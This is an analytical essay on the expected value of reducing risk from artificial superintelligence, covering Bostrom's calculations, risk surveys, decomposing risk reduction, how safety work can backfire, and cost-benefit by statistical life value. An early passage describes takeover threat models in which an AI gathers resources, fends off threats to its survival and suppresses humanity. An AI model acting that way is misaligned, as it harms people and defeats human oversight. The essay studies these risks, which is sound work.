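# How valuable is it to reduce the risk from artificial superintelligence? The expected value calculation and its premises

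## The argument and the calculation behind it

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain of interest. Many AI researchers and philosophers regard it as a major source of existential risk, meaning the risk of an existential catastrophe: human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. Many people therefore infer that any action that lowers the risk has extremely high expected value. This inference rests on a calculation in which the size of the risk matters less than it seems to.

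The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, describe two ways ASI could cause such a catastrophe. In a takeover, a system gathers resources and fends off threats to its survival to achieve its aims, and eventually eliminates or permanently suppresses human beings. In an entrenchment, an authoritarian leader gets ASI first, uses it to dominate the world, and hands control to an ASI successor with the same ideology. Neither has to cause extinction or leave the universe empty. A ruling ASI might settle the stars and run an enormous workforce, mostly of AIs, whose lives could go well or badly, so the value of what follows the catastrophe need not be zero.

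The definition of existential catastrophe used here follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Besides extinction, it includes humanity never reaching technological maturity, reaching it in an irremediably flawed way, or reaching it in good shape and later being ruined. The exact boundary is open to dispute, and in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) surveys the candidate definitions and asks, among other things, whether the loss should be defined as one of potential or of expected value. An event that cut the chance of a splendid future from 50% to 1% would destroy most of the expected value but, strictly, none of the potential. A calculation can tolerate this vagueness as long as the probability and the loss refer to the same event. It gives the wrong answer if someone multiplies the probability of a broad class of bad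 outcomes by the loss from extinction.

The expected value (EV) of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) gives the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300. The ticket's expected value is 0.01 × £300 = £3, so by this standard it is a good buy at £2 and a bad one at £4. Raising the chance of winning from 1% to 3% would be worth 0.02 × £300 = £6, and so would raising it from 50% to 52%.

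### Bostrom's argument

The modern form of the argument began with the question of how much is lost when space settlement is delayed. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people could live around the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own. Assuming 10^13 stars and ten billion biological humans per star, he got 10^23 people at a time, which means that each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. He concluded that utilitarians should care far more about whether settlement happens than about when, even though these losses seem to give them an overwhelming reason to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, and no realistic policy would change the date of settlement by more than decades. His practical advice to them was "Minimize existential risk!"

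A decade later he made the case without leaving Earth. Suppose the planet stays habitable for another billion years and sustains at least a billion people throughout. At roughly a hundred years per life, that gives:

10^9 people × 10^9 years ÷ 10^2 years per life = 10^16 lives

Next take a very small reduction in existential risk, one millionth of one percentage point. As a probability this is 10^-6 × 10^-2 = 10^-8, and the expected gain is:

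10^-8 × 10^16 lives = 10^8 lives

That is 100 million lives, or in Bostrom's phrasing at least a hundred times the value of a million lives. He then repeats the calculation for a civilisation of digital minds, assuming 10^52 lives, a 1% chance that this figure is right, and a risk reduction of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point. He values this reduction at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20, but his inputs give 10^30. The error of ten orders of magnitude doesn't change the conclusion, which suggests that the argument depends little on precision when the future is this large.

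The argument depends a good deal on ethics. Bostrom assumes that lives usually have significant positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value does not depend on when it occurs or on whether the person already exists. These assumptions come close to totalism, the view that an outcome is better the more total wellbeing it contains, whoever exists. He adopts them as a simple case and does not try to settle whether they are true. He derives the rule that we should maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe, but offers it only as a rule of thumb.

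The calculation also leaves out how to achieve the risk reduction and how much that would cost. The figure of 100 million lives is the value of the reduction if someone could achieve it.

### The formula

Evaluating a programme means comparing the world with it to the world without it. Let p be the probability of an ASI catastrophe without the programme, and Δp the amount by which the programme lowers p. Let Vs be the expected value of the future if the catastrophe does not happen, and Vc its expected value if it does. Let C be the programme's cost, in the same units as the values.

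Without the programme, the expected value of the future is:

p × Vc + (1 − p) × Vs

With it, the expected value is:

(p − Δp) × Vc + (1 − p + Δp) × Vs − C

Subtract the first line from the second. The terms in p cancel, and what remains is the value of the programme:

**EV = Δp × (Vs − Vc) − C**

The programme moves a small probability, Δp, from the bad future to the good one, so its expected gain is Δp times the difference in value between them. An action aimed at an event in the next few decades can therefore have an expected value that, as Toby Ord puts it in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, scales with the whole of humanity's longterm potential. In Bostrom's example, Δp is 10^-8, Vs is 10^16 lives, and Vc and C are both zero.

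The calculation includes the reduction in risk but not the level of risk. A programme that lowers the probability of catastrophe from 50% to 49.999% is worth as much as one that lowers it from 1% to 0.999%, if the other terms are the same. A high risk therefore does not by itself make any action valuable, because there may be no useful way to spend money on reducing it.

High risk can still matter through the other terms. If a programme removes a fixed fraction f of whatever risk exists, then Δp = f × p, and doubling the risk doubles the benefit. The assumption that a programme works this way needs its own support. High risk can also weaken the case for reducing it. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that it does so across a range of assumptions, because a species that faces such risk century after century has less of a future to save, although he grants that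 the opposite view is natural.

The derivation assumes that the programme changes the odds of catastrophe but leaves Vs and Vc unchanged. Real programmes have side effects, and if one of them lowers the value of the surviving future, that loss applies in every world where humanity survives, which may be nearly all of them. The gain applies only in the fraction Δp of worlds where the programme prevents the catastrophe. If Δp is 1 in 100,000, p is small and Vc is zero, a side effect that made the surviving future about one part in 100,000 worse would cancel the whole benefit. The derivation also values the rescued worlds at Vs, which is an average over all futures without the catastrophe. Worlds that only just escape it may be worse than average, or may suffer another disaster soon after.

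### A billion-dollar programme

To put numbers in, Greaves and MacAskill choose figures that they mean to be too low. Expert judgement, they report, tends to put the probability of existential catastrophe from ASI at 1 to 10%, and the median answer in a 2018 survey of 352 AI researchers was 5%. They assume only 0.1% over the coming century. They then estimate that 1 billion dollars of carefully targeted spending would avert the catastrophe in at least 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. Multiplying the two gives:

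Δp = 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

The running example is a $1 billion programme that lowers the probability of an ASI catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, or 0.001 percentage points.

The 0.1% used for p is well below the survey estimates, but no survey or experiment supports the assumption that 1% of that risk would be averted. Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. Whether the resulting Δp is realistic is a separate and difficult question. The answer also depends on p, because using the surveyed 5% instead of 0.1%, with the same 1% averted, would make Δp fifty times larger.

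Greaves and MacAskill compare the programme with distributing insecticide-treated bednets, which protect sleepers from malarial mosquitoes. According to 2020 figures from the charity evaluator GiveWell, bednets save a life for about 4,000 dollars, or 0.025 lives per 100 dollars. Greaves and MacAskill treat this as roughly the most good that money can do in the near term, though they allow that something more speculative, or work against factory farming, might do more.

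The figure is still roughly right. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, gives an average of 5,500 dollars per life saved for the nets it funded in 2022 to 2024, and a range of 3,500 to 5,500 dollars across its four recommended programmes. In May 2026 GiveWell approved its largest grant to date, 276 million dollars for net campaigns in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It expects the grant to avert 67,000 deaths (*Against Malaria Foundation*, 2026), at a slightly lower cost of about 4,100 dollars each. Even for this well-studied intervention, the 25th and 75th percentiles of GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimate for the grant differ by a factor of almost four, though the uncertainty about ASI is far greater.

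At 4,000 dollars a life, 1 billion dollars spent on nets saves 250,000 people. The smallest future that Greaves and MacAskill consider contains 10^14 lives, which corresponds to an Earthbound humanity of ordinary size lasting about a million years. If the catastrophe would wipe out all of that value, the programme saves 10^-5 × 10^14 = 10^9 lives in expectation. That is one dollar per life, which is 4,000 times better than nets. Greaves and colleagues do nearly the same calculation in pounds, and find that a £10,000 donation does as much good as saving 10,000 lives, compared with roughly four lives if it goes to the best short-term charities.

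### What "extremely high" means

People who say that reducing ASI risk has extremely high expected value may be making any of three claims, and the evidence needed differs greatly between them.

The weakest standard is that the benefits exceed the costs. A finance ministry would apply this test, with C measured in money and each life saved given a monetary value. It is also the natural standard for Shulman and Thornley (2024). *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* argues that democratic governments cannot use a prominent argument from the far future to guide policy, because it implies that humanity should reduce existential risk even if the present generation must make extreme sacrifices.

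A stronger claim is that the programme does more good than the best other use of the money. C is then the good that the 1 billion dollars would otherwise do, which is 250,000 lives saved by the bednet yardstick. Greaves and MacAskill argue for something like this when they claim that the best attainable benefits to the far future are "many times greater" than those in the near term.

The strongest claim is that the programme is at least millions of times more valuable than the alternatives. Bostrom's description of a scale "many orders of magnitude greater" than the alternatives is a version of this claim. So is what Thorstad calls the astronomical value thesis, that the best available options for reducing existential risk today have astronomical value.

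The formula shows how far apart these are. With Δp fixed at 1 in 100,000, each claim requires the catastrophe to destroy at least a certain amount of value:

| Claim about the 1 billion dollar programme | Lives it must save in expectation | Loss from the catastrophe (Vs − Vc) this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits exceed costs, if a life counts as 1 million dollars (a round number for illustration) | 1,000 | 100 million lives |
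| It does more good than bednets | 250,000 | 25 billion lives |
| It does a million times more good than bednets | 250 billion | 25 million billion lives (2.5 × 10^16) |

The first threshold is a small fraction of the people now alive. The second is about three times the present world population, so the deaths of everyone alive today would not reach it on their own. Even Bostrom's Earthbound future of 10^16 lives falls short of the third, since the programme then beats nets by a factor of only 400,000. Reaching a factor of a million at this Δp requires space settlement, digital minds or a much more crowded Earth. An objection may defeat the strongest claim without affecting the weakest.

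The case for extremely high value draws on the following premises, though the weaker claims can do without some of them:

- One billion dollars, well spent, can lower the probability of an ASI catastrophe by about 1 in 100,000.
- The lives of people alive today are enough to justify the cost, or else the lives of people who do not yet exist count as well.
- If the programme delays superintelligence, the delay costs less than the added safety is worth.
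- The future could hold a vast number of good lives, and it would be a loss if they never began.
- Humanity would survive for a long time after escaping this particular catastrophe.
- The future without an ASI catastrophe would be much better than the future after one.
- Very small changes in probability deserve their full weight, however large the stakes.
- The programme's overall effects are predictable enough for us to say that they are good.
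- No other use of the money would do as much good.

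## Estimating how much an action lowers the risk

Δp multiplies the value of everything the billion-dollar programme could save, and it has the least evidence of any term in the calculation. Estimating it requires the probability of catastrophe without the programme, p, and the share of p that the programme would remove. Researchers have run many surveys on p, but there is very little evidence on the share that the programme would remove.

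### The probability of catastrophe

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The paper came out in October 2025, but the answers date from October 2023. One group of 1,321 gave a probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Estimates also depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an event at Harvard where the audience, who were presumably worried already, answered nearly the same question before the discussion began. Their median fell between 40 and 60%.

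The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) has the newest expert figures. In May and June 2026, the institute asked a standing panel how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert gave 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 10% if it is so rapid that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The second figure is closer to what the calculation needs because it assumes something like ASI, but it still measures a different risk. It includes disasters that kill a tenth of humanity but leave its long-term prospects intact, and it excludes a permanent takeover without mass deaths.

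Many prominent people put the risk at 10% or more. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, lists 10 to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, 10 to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade above 10%, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). These estimates cover different outcomes, since Hubinger means everyone dying by about 2036 and some of the others include a loss of control in which nobody dies.

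### Whether such numbers can guide decisions

Hinton himself says that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). An insurer can count past car accidents, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's chance of hitting Earth from a physical model. For an AI catastrophe, there is no record of similar events and no accepted model, so forecasters rely on personal judgement. Their success in predicting elections or wars is weak evidence that they can predict an AI catastrophe, because elections and wars have plenty of precedents. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

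The wording of a question can greatly change people's probability estimates. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and also when machines would be able to do every occupation. The forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute found an even larger effect in 2023, when it asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% among those who answered with a percentage and about 1 in 15 million among those who answered in the form "1 in X". This is a particular problem for estimating Δp, because the effect of a single programme is the sort of tiny number that people struggle to express.

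Discussion may not resolve the disagreement. The institute also brought together 22 specialists and generalist forecasters who disagreed about AI. The worried group estimated a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptical group estimated 0.12%.

Agreement can also mislead. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), 241 language models answered the question that Grace and colleagues used. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the human experts gave. But the models learned from much the same text, so their answers provide far less evidence than 241 independent opinions would.

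Short-range forecasts have done better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecasts of 2025 scores on tests of AI research skills were mostly accurate. Three quarters of the same forecasters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level machine intelligence would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their success in predicting the next year's test scores only weakly supports that judgement.

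The usual reply is that a ministry that refuses to estimate Δp still has to decide. If it turns the programme down, it acts as if Δp × (Vs − Vc) were smaller than C, and if it funds the programme, it acts as if the product were larger. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes a similar case for using subjective estimates even though no objective probability is available. The ministry also needs to know only whether Δp is above or below a threshold. If the catastrophe would mean the loss of 10^14 lives, the programme does 4,000 times as much good as bednets, so Δp could be as low as 2.5 × 10^-9 and the programme would still match them. If the loss is smaller, there is less room for error, and an unreliable estimate becomes a real problem.

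Narayanan and Kapoor still favour policies that help on balance even if the risk turns out to be negligible. This rule doesn't require a probability of doom, but it excludes measures that are worthwhile only if the risk is substantial, and forgoing those is itself a bet that p is low. The objection seems more damaging to estimates of how much an action lowers the risk, because for p we can at least compare thousands of answers.

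### From p to Δp

One way to make Δp less of a leap is to split the share of the risk removed into four smaller shares:

Δp = p × a × b × c × d

Here a is the share of the risk that realistic efforts could remove. Some catastrophes might happen whatever safety researchers do, for instance if a government ignores their advice and builds the system. The share of this removable risk that the whole field removes is b, and c is the share of the field's achievement that comes from one more billion dollars. The last factor, d, is the share of this contribution that would not have happened anyway.

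Suppose the field will spend 20 billion dollars in total before ASI arrives. An average billion then accounts for a twentieth of what the field achieves. The best projects usually get money first, so suppose the last billion achieves half as much as the average one, which makes c a fortieth. For d, suppose three fifths of the work would have happened anyway, because other funders would have paid for it or developers would have fixed the problem for commercial reasons.

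| Factor | Illustrative value | Risk removed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| p, the probability of catastrophe | 5% | |
| a, what any effort could remove | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| b, what the whole field removes | 1/5 | 0.5 |
| c, what one more billion dollars adds | 1/40 | 0.0125 |
| d, what would not have happened anyway | 2/5 | 0.005 |

The result is 5 in 100,000, five times the Δp of the running example. Only the 5% comes from a survey, and the other values illustrate the method. Together the four shares come to a thousandth of the risk. Greaves and MacAskill assume a reduction of a hundredth, and their Δp is smaller only because their p is fifty times lower.

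The same steps apply to adding one more researcher. In that case, c is that person's share of the field's work, and d depends on how good the next candidate for the job would have been.

Δp is still a guess, even when it is split into four shares. If each share could be half or double its value in the table, Δp could be anywhere from about 3 in a million to 8 in 10,000, a 256-fold range that doesn't include any uncertainty about p. But the split lets critics dispute specific parts of the estimate. For example, a critic who thinks developers would do the work anyway can lower d and see how much Δp changes.

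Multiplying averages can also give the wrong answer, because the factors may be correlated. For example, two views might seem equally likely. On the first, alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) is very hard, so p is 9% and effort could remove a tenth of it. On the second, alignment is fairly easy, so p is 1% and effort could remove nine tenths of it. The average p is 5% and the average removable share is a half, which suggests that 2.5 percentage points are removable. But under each view, only 0.9 percentage points are removable. It is safer to calculate Δp within each view and then average the results.

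Survey respondents presumably gave the 5% for the world they expect, in which people work on safety. Their p is then the risk that remains after the field's efforts, but the calculation should start from the risk without the field. With the values in the table, that risk would be about 5.6%, so the correction is small here. It would be large if the field were very effective.

### Published estimates

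Greaves and MacAskill do not break down their figure for ASI, but they make estimates for two other risks that are useful for comparison. NASA's Spaceguard Survey, a programme to track asteroids, had cost 71 million dollars by 2012 and had found almost all of the largest ones. For pandemics they combine published risk estimates with a figure of 250 billion dollars for strengthening health systems. Converted to a common scale, their numbers are:

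| Work | Risk over the next century | Assumed effect and cost | Fall in extinction or existential risk per 1 billion dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | Impact: 1 in 150 million | Prevents 5% of the extinctions that impacts would cause, for 1.2 billion dollars | 3 in a trillion |
| Strengthening health systems | Extinction from a pandemic: 1 in 22,000 | Removes 1% of the risk, for 250 billion dollars | 2 in a billion |
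| Targeted work on ASI | Catastrophe: 1 in 1,000 | Removes 1% of the risk, for 1 billion dollars | 1 in 100,000 |

(The asteroid row also assumes that a large impact has a 1% chance of ending humanity. The original survey did better than the search for what remains, at about 5 in a billion per billion dollars.)

The estimates rise as the evidence gets thinner. Astronomers can count asteroids, but nobody has observed an ASI catastrophe or a prevented one. ASI may well be the greater danger and the cheaper one to reduce, so this pattern alone doesn't discredit the estimates. In the last two rows, work on ASI comes out about 5,500 times better than strengthening health systems. A factor of 22 comes from the size of the risk, and a factor of 250 comes from the assumed cost of removing 1% of it. Most of the advantage therefore comes from the one number that is not based on any data. Greaves and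 MacAskill point out that their pandemic figure is deliberately conservative, because it prices a very broad programme at the upper end of its likely cost.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, takes a more cautious approach in its cross-cause cost-effectiveness model (2023), a tool for comparing projects in different fields. Its users set a probability that a project has any effect on existential risk, a probability that the effect is harmful, and a range for its size. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a project has a 3% chance of making any difference. If it does, there is a 70% chance that it lowers the risk by one percentage point and a 30% chance that it raises the risk by the same amount. The expected reduction is:

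0.03 × (0.7 − 0.3) × 1 = 0.012 percentage points

Counting every effect as a benefit would give an expected reduction of 0.03. If the action is as likely to harm as to help, the expected reduction is zero, however large the effects are.

The economist Gan (2026) gets a much more optimistic result in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, which models how a lab divides its computing power. The model covers an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the top experts. At full speed, the lab gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Gan then moves compute from customers to safety, most of it early on, so customers lose about two months' worth of services. In the model, this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower.

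That reduction, from one lab changing its priorities, is between a third and nearly half of the whole risk. But Gan says explicitly that the numbers describe a scenario built from risk judgements and are not estimates of real probabilities. The model assumes that safety research produces knowledge that scales down every later danger, so its results are not evidence that the research works that well. The model is more informative about timing. If knowledge does accumulate like this, early safety work is worth more than late work because it protects against more of the danger.

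### Safety spending then and now

When Greaves and MacAskill wrote in 2021, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was the only major foundation with a focus on ASI, and it spent under 30 million dollars a year on the problem. The billion dollars in their estimate would have covered more than 33 years of that spending, so they were estimating the effect of enormous growth in the field rather than of a small addition to it.

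The field has grown a good deal since. Britain started its government AI safety body in 2023 with an initial £100 million. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical safety research in a single call for proposals, more than it had been spending on the whole area in a year. OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, but dissolved the team responsible the following year. A total that includes the companies is hard to estimate because much of what they do to make a model reliable also makes it more useful. Gan notes that outsiders can detect and count computing power more easily than they can tell safety research from capability research.

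How much this lowers the value of another billion depends on how quickly returns diminish. A common assumption is that each doubling of total spending removes the same amount of risk. Suppose the billion in the running example would have lowered the risk by 1 in 100,000 if 300 million dollars had already been spent. If 3 billion had already been spent, the same billion would lower the risk by about a fifth as much, or 2 in a million. If 10 billion had been spent, it would lower the risk by about a fifteenth as much. These starting totals are illustrative, but the general conclusion is that an estimate of Δp from 2021 needs a discount before anyone uses it for a grant in 2026.

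Other changes have the opposite effect. A p of 5% instead of 0.1% would easily outweigh a fall to a fifth. Researchers can also now study agents that have misbehaved in practice, whereas in 2021 they had to reason mostly about systems that did not exist. The growth of safety spending also matters less if capability spending has grown faster, because there is more to make safe.

Many people who lead work on existential risk now think the field is shorter of talent than of money. If they are right, a billion dollars might mostly raise salaries. Compute could absorb more money than hiring can, particularly if AI systems do a growing part of the research. Time is another limit. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.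 If he is right, a programme that takes five years to spend its budget will do much of its work too late.

Greaves and MacAskill concede that neglect is crucial to their argument. They are not sure the argument would still hold if the world already spent 10% of its economic output on the most valuable work of this kind. Present spending is far below that, so more safety work could still be worthwhile even after the field grows a lot. But a multiplier of thousands calculated for a nearly empty field should not be applied unchanged to a larger one.

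### How safety work can raise the risk

So far we have assumed that Δp is positive. It could also be negative in several known ways, apart from any effects that nobody can foresee.

The most familiar concern is that safety research speeds up capabilities. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Christiano and other safety researchers developed it to make systems do what people want, but it also helped turn language models into products like ChatGPT, which drew a great deal of money into AI. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano replies that companies would soon have found something similar, so the research sped up capabilities only slightly, while it gave safety researchers a basis for later work. That seems a reasonable defence,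 but if companies would soon have found the method anyway, most of its safety benefit would have arrived anyway too.

Because the programme's benefit is so small, bringing ASI forward even slightly could cancel it. Suppose one extra month to prepare for ASI would lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The programme in the running example lowers it by 0.001 points, so it would cancel its own benefit if it brought ASI forward by a hundredth of a month, or about seven hours. The 0.1 is a guess, and at a tenth of that value the threshold would be about three days. Either way, a funder who claims a Δp of this size is implicitly claiming to know the programme's effect on timing to within hours or days. Some kinds of work, such as planning for emergencies or testing whether a model's safeguards hold, are less likely to bring ASI forward.

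A safety test can also raise the risk by giving false reassurance. A cautious developer with a dangerous model and no good way to test it might release it with a probability of 10%. If a safety team then provides a test that catches 80% of dangerous models, and the developer releases whatever passes, the chance that this model gets out doubles to 20%. But if a reckless developer would have released the model 90% of the time, the same test lowers that chance to 20%. So the value of a test depends on what developers would do without one, and tests look much more valuable where competition pushes developers to release quickly.

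It also depends on whether the test measures safety at all. Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues found in *Safetywashing* (2024) that scores on many safety benchmarks rise along with models' general capabilities. A company could then present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. Evaluators can limit the damage by publishing how often their tests miss a dangerous model and by treating a pass as weak evidence of safety.

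The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, go further and argue that safety measures can do harm even when they do their job. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling. Giving her the chalk means that she falls from a greater height. Applied to AI, the argument runs:

- At some point a safety failure will occur, meaning roughly an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
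- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go.
- Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
- We should not do what we expect to make things worse.

It follows that we should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues treat this as a puzzle and consider three strategies, each of which gives up one premise. An optimist rejects the first premise, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. A mitigator rejects the second, because preparation could limit the damage of even a late failure. The last strategy, which they call holism, is to reject the third premise as too narrow, because people may learn from a single failure and AI may do enough good in the meantime to make up for it.

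They reply to the optimist that safety depends on fallible people and devices, and that the last steps towards perfection are the hardest, while causing damage doesn't require such precision. They think using powerful AI to improve safety doesn't help enough, because the same abilities can be used to cause harm, and harmful uses need to get ahead of safety measures only once.

This is a good argument against expecting a perfect record forever, but a less convincing reason to think that a large failure is certain. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median probability of 62% to a much smaller event, AI causing at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage by 2050. The philosophers' premise is easier to accept because they set no deadline, but it is still a strong assumption.

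The formula also asks for something slightly different from the severity of the first failure. It asks whether an existential catastrophe happens. An early, survivable failure could prevent one by frightening people into acting, and some of the institute's forecasters do expect warning events to bring in protective rules before AI kills on a vast scale. Suppose an early failure always has this effect. Without safety work, let there be an 80% chance of an early failure. In the remaining 20% of cases AI reaches a dangerous level of power, and there it fails half the time, which gives a 10% probability of catastrophe. Safety work lowers the chance of an early failure to 40%, so AI reaches the dangerous level in 60% of cases. What happens next depends on whether the safety methods still work on very powerful systems:

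- If they cut the chance of failure there to 10%, the probability of catastrophe falls to 0.6 × 0.1 = 6%.
- If they cut it only to 30%, the probability rises to 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%.

In the second case, the safety work helps at every stage but still raises the total risk, because it removes warnings that would have led to something better. This is a serious argument against methods that make today's systems look well behaved but will stop working later. It barely applies to methods that will keep working, and it is much weaker if people tend to ignore warnings or would learn the same lesson from smaller incidents, with far fewer than 10,000 deaths.

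### Signs that an estimate is a guess

Every available estimate of Δp for ASI involves guessing, some much more than others. A single round percentage for the share of risk removed, with no account of which catastrophes the work would prevent or how, is a guess about the entire question. Greaves and MacAskill's 1% is an example. They present it as a lower bound ("at the very least"), but that requires an argument that the true value could not be smaller, and any programme might achieve nothing.

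An estimate of how much a billion dollars would lower the risk should change if the field's budget grows tenfold, the expected date of ASI moves, or the money goes to a different kind of project. If it doesn't, it probably reflects a general feeling that the work is worthwhile. Rephrasing the estimate is another test. Someone who readily says that a programme will remove "a hundredth of a percent" of the risk can try saying that it would save one of 10,000 worlds heading for catastrophe, and then describe what would happen differently in that world.

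The most important omission is the chance that the programme increases the risk, by speeding up AI capabilities or falsely reassuring people. An estimate that can only be zero or positive rules this out in advance. The programme could still compare favourably with bednets if the estimated size of Δp were far off, but not if its sign were wrong, because the enormous stakes would then count against the programme.

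## Counting only the people alive today

In Bostrom's argument, nearly all the value at stake is in the lives of people who don't exist yet, and many people doubt that it would be a loss if they never did. But an ASI catastrophe could also kill everyone alive now, so the case for preventing it doesn't rest entirely on future generations. If only present people count, and the catastrophe would kill them all, Vs − Vc is about 8.2 billion lives. That is a small fraction of the 10^14 lives in the smallest future that Greaves and MacAskill consider, but governments routinely spend large sums to save far fewer people.

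### The value of a statistical life

To compare lives with money, governments use the value of a statistical life (VSL): the amount people will pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains it with an example. In the EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, 100,000 people would each pay an average of 100 dollars to lower their risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. The group can then expect one death fewer, and for this it would pay:

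100,000 people × $100 = $10 million

So the VSL is 10 million dollars. It is not the price of any particular person's life, and the same people might pay far more to rescue someone who would otherwise certainly die.

Economists can ask people what they would pay, or observe what they do, for instance when they buy smoke alarms or accept dangerous work. American agencies rely mainly on wages. A typical study compares the pay of workers who are similar in age, education and so on, but whose jobs have different death rates. If jobs with an extra 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death pay 1,000 dollars more a year, the VSL is again 10 million dollars. Whether wages work this way is disputed. *Risk without reward* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, calls wage compensation for hazardous work a myth.

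The table of annual updates to the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a VSL of 14.2 million dollars for 2025, up from 9.1 million for 2012. Other countries generally have lower values because their people have less to spend. *The value of a statistical life* (Kniesner and Viscusi, 2019) describes the VSL as a "local tradeoff rate" between money and the risk of death, which means that it holds for small changes in risk. Someone who pays 100 dollars to avoid a risk of 1 in 100,000 could not pay 5 million dollars to avoid a risk of 50%. The VSL suits the billion-dollar programme well, because the programme lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, but it is much less suited to plans to remove a large risk.

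The American government has recently become less committed to the method. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reports that the EPA stopped putting a monetary value on the lives saved by cutting fine particles and ozone, saying its past estimates were too uncertain. Viscusi, who helped develop the method, called a value of zero "unprecedented", according to Carrier Management (2026). An agency that applied the EPA's reasoning to ASI safety would presumably not count its benefits either.

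### A 400 billion dollar package

Shulman and Thornley use the VSL to argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even if future generations do not matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. Toby Ord's estimates for the three add up to a risk of at least 17% over the next century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk stays constant. On these figures, an average American has roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

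Their package includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than 400 billion dollars over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They then work out the benefit to Americans:

- A catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of at most 9 billion people, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
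- Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At 7 million dollars per life, those lives are worth 1.27 trillion dollars.
- If the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces it to 1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 = 646 billion dollars.

The package passes the test because its benefit of 646 billion dollars exceeds its cost of 400 billion. It passes even if Americans born in the meantime don't count, since about 80% of the benefit, or 517 billion dollars, goes to those already alive. Most of the inputs are conservative. The VSL of 7 million dollars was the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, and 7% was the highest discount rate in official use. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefits over five times the costs. Also using the department's main VSL for that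 year and a 3% discount rate would make the benefits more than 20 times the costs.

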